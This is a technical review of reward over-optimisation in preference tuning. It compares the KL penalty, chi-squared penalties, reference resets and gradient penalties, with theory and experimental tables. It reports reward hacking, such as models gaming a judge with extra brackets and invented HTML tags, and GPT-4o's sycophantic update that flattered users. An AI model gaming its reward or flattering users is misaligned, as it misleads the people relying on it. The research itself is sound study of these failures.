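The divergence sets one limit. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, a standard inequality holds:

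E_P(f) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q(exp(f))

Let P be the tuned policy, Q the reference policy, and f the answer's reward above the mean, multiplied by a positive number t. Since rewards under Q are normal, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the same straight line in d that the earlier calculation gave for the tilted policy.

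The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact rewards of the compared answers could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Allowing for chance in how many answers are relevant, the limit becomes

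gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers gets within a constant factor of this limit. These comparisons rank the answers completely if the labels have no noise.

If the theorem describes real training, returns to data diminish quickly. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. The useful divergence grows with log M, so doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats to it.

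This is hard to turn into a rule for PPO. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data limit takes over at 13 nats, far below the 112 to 261 nats that Wang and colleagues measured. The theorem also bounds the gain but does not predict a fall. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the data, so optimising it further never lowers the true reward on average. A real reward model has systematic errors, which cause the fall.

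To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, these are the shares of the variation that each formula explained:

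| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes √log M from log M. This is because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √log M is nearly linear in log M. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies, but log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy.

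Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and also reweighted the same sampled answers to imitate the tilted policy, but they did not train a policy. Their results therefore describe how well a reward model can select from the starting model's answers. PPO and DPO can produce answers that would almost never appear in such a sample, and reward models may be less reliable on those answers.

### A deployed case

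In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

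Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. So a deployed model can get worse in an important way while the developer's main measurements look good, including some not used in training.

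The case is weaker evidence that the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues. OpenAI published no curve of reward or divergence, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better. The update also changed the reward, along with the handling of memory and newer data, so the trouble may have come from choosing a worse reward rather than from optimising the old one too far.

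In a later case, some of OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the company traced this to a reward signal that scored answers containing such creatures above otherwise similar answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed that it also mentioned goblins unusually often.

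## Does the KL penalty prevent over-optimisation?

Developers add the KL penalty largely to prevent over-optimisation. The best-known over-optimisation curves come from PPO runs without the penalty, so they don't show whether it would have helped.

The argument for the penalty is that a policy close to the reference model gives answers like those in the reward model's training data, where errors should be modest. The inequality that gave the divergence limit in the previous section makes this precise. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the size of the reward model's error, h(y). For any positive number λ,

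E_π(h) ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref(exp(λh))) / λ

where E_ref averages over the reference model's answers. The last term doesn't change during training, so the limit on the average error grows only if the KL divergence grows. For example, if the errors on the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proxy can overstate the policy's true reward by at most √(2KL) on average, which is 4 points at 8 nats.

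The argument is incomplete because the last term can be infinite. It is finite only if large errors are exponentially rare among the reference model's answers.

### The same curve with and without a penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. At every weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With a penalty, the gold score levelled off earlier in training, so the effect was much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

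The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence. But the gold score did not rise with it, so the gap between the two scores widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from the reference model, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The finding comes from one set of tasks and one pair of model sizes, so it is weak evidence that the penalty is useless. But stopping early helps only if the run stops near the peak, and the penalty's formula doesn't indicate where the peak is.

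### Rare answers with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where the last term of the inequality is infinite. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

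"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous proxy reward.

Suppose the share of the reference model's answers with a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. The average reward is then 1.5, and answers above t average 1.5t. The policies in the table give answers above t more often but otherwise do not change the reference model's distribution.

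| t | Share above t, reference model | Share above t, new policy | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^−12 | 1% | about 150 | 0.22 |
| 10^6 | 10^−18 | 0.1% | about 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10^8 | 10^−24 | 0.01% | about 15,000 | 0.0045 |

In the first row, a penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts 0.02 from a reward of about 150. The rows below it have higher rewards and smaller penalties because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer is, and here that logarithm grows far more slowly than the reward. If the share of answers with rewards above t fell as e^(−t) instead, putting 1% of answers above 10,000 would take a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

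None of this improves the answers, because if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has almost the same average true reward as the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They find the same failure when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only answers above a high proxy reward, so the cause is the errors in the proxy reward rather than the KL divergence.

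However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Once the policy reaches that target, making the rare exploits more extreme raises the reward more than improving ordinary answers does.

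A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. This is harmless if extreme rewards are only errors, but it causes a problem if they are real. Capping a trading system's rewards, for instance, would remove its incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller.

### When large errors are exponentially rare

The result reverses if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed. The tilted policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((true reward + error)/β), which is exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards. If true rewards under the reference model are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted policy raises their average by 1/β, just as it would with a perfect reward model. The gain is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β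 = 0.1. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as the true reward has no upper limit.

In these idealised cases, the KL penalty may fail to prevent over-optimisation when errors are heavy-tailed. It is not needed for that purpose when errors are independent and light-tailed, because over-optimisation does not occur.

Real reward models probably fall in between, because their errors depend on the answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of true reward, yet optimisation still fails. True rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward is exact when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, but for the middling answers between those values it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in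 800 is a middling answer whose error lifts its proxy reward above 6, while only about one in a billion has a true reward that high. Selecting for a high proxy reward therefore selects middling answers. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward approaches 0 as the selection becomes stricter. It actually approaches 1, because the best middling answers need slightly smaller errors to reach a high proxy reward, but in both cases the true reward stops improving.

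To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one they found was very improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

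The tested reward models therefore look light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. If the errors are light-tailed, the falls that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are linked, because the features that earn an undeserved score may also make an answer worse. It is also possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

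### The case for a chi-squared penalty

The KL divergence is insensitive to rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − 1

An answer that has become a million times as likely counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average. In the table above, the KL divergence falls from 0.22 in the first row to 0.0045 in the last, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10^8 to 10^16.

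Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have some positive correlation r on the reference model's answers. The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on those answers. The proxy is then r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

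gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations if χ² is 4. If χ² is 9, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any increase. The bound holds even for heavy-tailed rewards, as long as their variance is finite.

But the guarantee is too weak for ordinary preference tuning. The chi-squared divergence is never smaller than e^KL − 1, so at a KL of 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The theorem is still a reason to prefer the shape of the chi-squared penalty.

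Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in practice, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered the median score over five runs to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The chi-squared runs varied less, but the 0.13 difference between the two medians is smaller than the spread of the KL runs.

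Laidlaw and colleagues also found that, in a simulation of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on the policy's actions brought no improvement over the starting policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising divergence in the situations the policy reached, together with its actions, cut the loss by about a third, and KL worked nearly as well as chi-squared for this. A chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt doesn't have this problem, but they expect what the penalty covers to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

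### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring the idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss. Writing t for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward becomes

r̂(x, y) = β(t + log t)

This corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL term is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, which makes DPO's inversion of the formula fail.

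The combined penalty limits how much the policy can favour any one answer. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty, but only by about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the KL penalty at β = 0.1 gave the best answer, C, a probability of 0.999, while the combined penalty gives it 0.40. The policy therefore gets less reward if C really is the best answer, but loses less if the reward model is wrong about C.

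Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an answer that is missing from the data. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times. One has a true reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as do all the remaining answers. If neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, the KL-tilted policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that answer about 0.5% of the time, and the average rises to 0.50. The example also shows likelihood displacement, because the KL penalty makes the decent answer much less likely even though it appears in the data.

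The KL penalty would work in this example with a better choice of β, since the average true reward is 0.47 at β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues prove that, even at the best β, DPO's remaining shortfall shrinks much more slowly than χPO's as the data grow. They also prove in general that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, without the global coverage that DPO's guarantee needs. But the best β for χPO depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

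They tested both methods by training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the differences between the methods are within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is far too small. Some of this advantage arises because χPO stays closer to the reference model at the same β. χPO also over-optimised at β = 0.05, where training for four epochs lowered its score by 8.5 points.

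### Repairing the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet object to relying on restraints like the KL penalty. They call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward but leaves the reward unchanged. They would rather correct the reward.

One way to reduce over-optimisation is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their errors cancel out. A more cautious version also subtracts a measure of how much the models disagree from the average. Neither method helps with errors that all the models share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some.

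Pessimistic methods instead maximise the reward in the worst plausible case. If the rewards of A, B and C (1, 1 and 2) may be wrong by up to 3 points in total, an error would hurt most on the answer the policy gives most often. The safest policy therefore gives each answer a third of the time, ignoring the reward model's ranking.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet propose minimising the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available under the same errors. If C's reward is overstated, a policy that favours C gets less reward, but the best available reward also falls. The policy with the least worst-case regret gives C 56% of the time and A and B 22% each, so it hedges against errors while still following the ranking.

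One study compared these methods by tuning a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty in any run. The proxy reward model agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs.

| Method | Highest gain in gold reward | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 33 |
| Average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
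| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Both ensembles and the pessimistic method peaked below plain PPO. Comparing peaks is a harsh test because it ignores whether a method slows the decline afterwards, and the ensemble results come from a paper promoting a rival method. The regret method also has limits. At its best point, the proxy reward had still risen by 1.10 more than the gold reward, and the gold reward could still fall if training continued. A simpler version of the method reached only 1.17.

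Other researchers change how training uses the reward model. For instance, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate gives better results than a KL penalty.

### What defenders of the penalty can reply

No reward model is perfect, so limiting the damage from its errors is valuable. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, performance improved slightly with the KL penalty and collapsed without it. Even *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which proposes a replacement, accepts that a token-level KL penalty significantly reduces the exploitation of reward errors, but it argues that the penalty also rules out useful changes.

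The KL divergence still matters in the proposed repairs. The regret method uses it to set how much more error to assume in the reward model as the policy moves away from the reference model. Like the KL penalty, the method therefore assumes that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts.

The KL divergence is also much easier to estimate than the chi-squared divergence. A sampled answer with a log-ratio of 20 contributes 20 to the KL average but 485 million to the chi-squared average, so a single answer can dominate the batch average. For developers who already tune β carefully, the measured gains from switching to a chi-squared penalty are small.

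The comparison with early stopping is harder for defenders of the KL penalty to answer. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for each penalty at its best weight, and finding that weight requires some measure of the true reward. A developer with such a measure could instead use it to pick the best checkpoint from an unpenalised run. The penalty may still make a good checkpoint easier to choose, because a run that has settled near its tilted policy changes little between checks, while an unpenalised run can pass its peak between them.

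## When do developers drop the penalty or move the reference model?

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using a KL penalty, at least when a program can check the answers. Dropping it is riskier when a learned reward model or a model judge supplies the reward. Some methods instead loosen the penalty by moving the reference model during training.

### Published practice

The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several reasoning projects that left out the KL penalty, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported substantial improvements. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describe two smaller projects that dropped it.

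Developers of larger models have also dropped the penalty. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes an open-weight model whose developers used GRPO without the KL term for mathematics, code and science. They do not say whether they kept the term for general training, where part of the reward came from a model trained on human preferences. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a later model in the series, gives an objective for coding and search agents that also has no KL term. Ackermann and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of Kimi K2 were an exception and kept the penalty.

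*Olmo 3* (2025) shows that developers also drop the KL penalty on tasks without checkable answers. About a fifth of the prompts used in reinforcement learning for its reasoning model were general chat, where a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The developers report that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

| Training run | Reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
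| DeepSeekMath (2024) | Learned reward model | β = 0.04 |
| DAPO (2025) | Checks | None |
| Skywork-OR1 (2025) | Checks | None, after a test at β = 0.001 |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning stage (2025) | Checks | None |
| Olmo 3, reasoning model (2025) | Checks, and a model judge for chat | None |
| GLM-5, agent stage (2026) | Mostly checks | None |
| Aryabhata 2 (2026) | Checks | None |

These developers all publish their methods, so the table may not represent practice at companies that don't.

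### Reasons for dropping it

The DAPO team argued that the penalty suits chat models, which should stay close to where they started, but that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move a long way. The Skywork developers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by putting k3 in the loss with β = 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the model back until its divergence from the reference was near zero, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems hardly improved any further. This is good evidence against that penalty, but weaker evidence against k1 in the reward, which worked better than k3 in the loss for Shah and colleagues.

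According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the developers of Open-Reasoner-Zero also found that the penalty limited growth in answer length. This is a weaker reason to drop the penalty, because some of that growth can come from GRPO's length bias.

Limited memory can be reason enough to drop the penalty. The *Aryabhata 2* developers had two H100 GPUs, which could not hold both the policy and the reference model. Speed is a less convincing reason in large runs. For the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, generating answers took about five times as much compute as training on them, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for data. An extra pass through a reference model would add little time.

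Developers who drop the reference model still limit the size of each update. In the agent stage of *GLM-5*, training ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model sampled it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO on models trained from scratch, using a KL penalty with β = 0.04, measured from the snapshot that generated the answers. When the researchers removed the penalty and gave a reward only at the end of each answer, the error rose during training. Because this penalty limits each update, as clipping does, the result supports limiting updates but is not evidence for keeping a fixed reference model.

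The choice may also matter less than the debate suggests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses established training methods and attributes essentially all its gains to better synthetic tasks and training environments.

### Why learned rewards are different

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the reward stays accurate however far the model moves. A program that compares final answers works equally well on unfamiliar reasoning. It also caps the reward, so once every answer to a prompt is correct, all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the model. A reward model, by contrast, is trained on a limited set of answers, and it would usually score some stranger answer even higher.

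Ackermann and colleagues compared a check with a judge for scoring answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy of the trained models.

| Training | Check, 0.5B model | Check, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
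| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the check, the penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without a penalty. Models got undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers did not tune β for these runs, so a better value might have made the penalty less harmful with the check.

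The *Olmo 3* developers used a model judge without a penalty and avoided this outcome, possibly because their default judge had 32 billion parameters and checks supplied the reward for most prompts. Their success is therefore poor evidence that a developer with a weak judge can safely drop the penalty.

For learned reward models, Wang, Liu and Blanchet also left out the penalty, but they replaced it with a correction to the reward.

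### Resetting the reference model

ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference model with the current policy when the reward stops improving. Its developers wanted to prevent the penalty from outweighing the reward as the policy moved away from the reference model.

In theory, resetting the reference model has the same effect as lowering β. If every stage reaches its tilted policy, k stages multiply each answer's probability by exp(r/β) k times, which is equivalent to one stage with a penalty weight of β/k. In the earlier example, one stage at β = 1 raises the probability of the best answer, C, from 0.05 to 0.13, and a second stage raises it to 0.28. A single stage at β = 0.5 also raises it from 0.05 to 0.28.

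Ackermann and colleagues found a large difference in practice. They used Dr. GRPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs and compared the final summaries with reference summaries.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
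| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. The researchers also tried lowering β to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third and so on, with the original reference model throughout. In theory, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting at every stage. It did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets.

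The resets did more than let the policy increase the proxy reward. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, but a much higher gold reward.

The larger Qwen model gained nothing from resets, and resetting the reference model during DPO changed win rates by less than 2 points in either direction. Oddly, the smaller Pythia model did better than the larger one with resets, so some of the gains may depend on the particular run.

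### A moving-average reference

Zhang and Ba move the reference model a little after every update. Writing θ for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference model's, they set

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

With η = 0.99, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each update. Deep Q-learning, an older reinforcement-learning method, similarly uses a slowly updated copy of a network to keep its training targets stable.

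Their analysis shows how this differs from a fixed reference. When the two models are close, the KL penalty acts like a spring, with a pull proportional to the gap δ between their weights. The stiffness λ is higher in directions where a change in the weights has more effect on the policy's probabilities. If the learning rate is α and the reward gradient g stays roughly constant, each update changes the gap in one such direction to

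δ ← (η − αβλ) δ + αg

The gap stops changing when

δ = αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

From then on, both models move by (1 − η)δ per update. Without a penalty the policy would move by αg, so the penalty multiplies its speed by (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ). With η = 0.99, the policy moves at half speed when αβλ is 0.01 and at a tenth of full speed when it is 0.09. With a fixed reference (η = 1), this speed is zero, and the policy stops once the penalty's pull balances the reward. A moving-average reference therefore slows the policy but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

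By the same equation, training is unstable if αβλ exceeds 1 + η in the stiffest direction, because the policy then overshoots the reference by more at each update.

Zhang and Ba's main results combine the moving reference with their top-k estimate of the KL divergence. The combination raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. In their search-engine experiments, most of the gain seems to come from the better estimate, which added 7.5 points to the average, while the moving reference with k3 added 3.6. The programming experiments by Xu and colleagues provide some separate evidence that moving the reference helps, since slowly updating it added about 2 points to PPO's score.

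### Penalising the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by steering training towards flat maxima, where small changes in the weights barely change the reward. After each reset, the gradient of the reward grew sharply and then shrank, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers.

They argue that at a flat maximum, where small changes to the policy's weights barely affect the proxy reward, small changes to an answer should also have little effect on its proxy reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy reward must be an error, so a policy at a flat maximum should produce fewer answers with such errors.

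They also prove a lower bound on the damage from sharp peaks. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers never differ by more than D. Let S be the share of answer pairs from the policy that are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is greater than D. The reward model's average loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(D))² S

With D = 0.5, K = 3 and S = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing, so the bound is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

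This led them to penalise the squared length of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty. The training code computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one setup this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

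The researchers tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and compared the final answers with reference answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
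| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In three runs of the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a new reward model, the gradient penalty did better twice. Resets did better in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

On GSM8K, the gradient penalty led to higher accuracy than the KL penalty or no penalty for each model and type of reward. With the gradient penalty, the smaller model reached 56.2% and the larger one 75.7% when the check supplied the reward, and 41.0% and 67.8% when the judge did. On MATH's competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% with no penalty. With no penalty, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 steps, while its accuracy on the easiest group rose slightly.

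Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theory. Their proof assumes that answers vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, but text is made of discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of similarity under which the true reward is smooth, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A reward model could also give undeserved high scores across a broad, flat region. A small gradient would then be misleading, and the gradient penalty might encourage reward hacking, though the researchers did not see this happen.

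The gradient penalty's results also depend on details that the theory does not explain. On the summarisation task, reusing the same answers for both gradients gave the smaller Pythia model a best score of 58.4%. Sampling new answers for the second gradient, which follows the mathematics more closely, gave 53.0%. Both scores are below the 62.2% for a KL penalty and 78.1% for resets in the main summarisation experiment, though the training lengths may have differed. The gradient penalty is promising, but it may not replace the KL penalty in much larger models.

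### Do unpenalised models drift far anyway?

A model can learn to pass a check without moving far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The closest policy in reverse KL that always answers correctly keeps only the reference model's correct answers and divides their probabilities by p. Each of these answers then has a log-ratio of −log p, so the KL divergence is also −log p. This is 1.4 nats for an initial success rate of 25% and 4.6 nats for 1%. These are minimums, and training may well move the model further.

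*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, proposes that online training tends to find solutions near the starting model. As Lambert recounts, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and measured how much worse the models became at older tasks. This forgetting correlated strongly with the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one (R² = 0.96). They measured this KL only on prompts from the new task, so a developer could use it to estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

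The researchers then tested two features of reinforcement learning separately: training on the model's own answers and lowering the probability of bad ones. Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole difference in forgetting, while lowering the probability of bad answers had no noticeable effect. A likely reason is that the model can only sample answers that already have some probability, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would almost never generate.

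This tendency does not replace a penalty when the reward is flawed. A nearby solution may still exploit the flaw, and many small steps can move a policy far from its starting point, as happened in the unpenalised runs of Gao and colleagues and of Wang, Liu and Blanchet.

Training on several objectives in turn can also erode earlier abilities, even when developers trust the rewards. The *GLM-5* developers deal with this in a final stage called on-policy distillation. The model writes answers to prompts from earlier stages, and the final checkpoints of those stages act as teachers. Each token's advantage is

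log(π_teacher(y_t|s_t) / π(y_t|s_t))

On-policy distillation is the token-level KL penalty with a teacher as the reference model and no other reward. The GLM-5 developers therefore let the model change freely while it learned to act as an agent, then used a KL divergence to pull it back towards what it had learned before. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also includes on-policy distillation after reinforcement learning.

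## How much variety do tuned models lose, and at which stage?

Tuned models lose much of the variety in their answers, even though developers also hope the KL penalty will preserve it. In one study, two fully trained 7-billion-parameter models kept only 38% and 34% of their base model's variety. The largest loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before any KL penalty applied.

### Measuring variety

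Most measures of variety use several answers to the same prompt. The simplest counts distinct n-grams (sequences of, say, one to five tokens). Longer texts contain more of them, so expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the count by the number expected from drawing as many tokens at random.

Other measures compare meanings. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, averaged over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers a sample effectively contains. For K answers, it takes the K-by-K matrix of similarities, divides it by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ_i, which sum to one:

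Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated. The table compares the two measures on three invented samples.

| Sixteen answers | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight copies each of two unrelated answers | 0.53 | 2.0 |
| Fifteen copies of one answer, and one unrelated answer | 0.125 | 1.3 |
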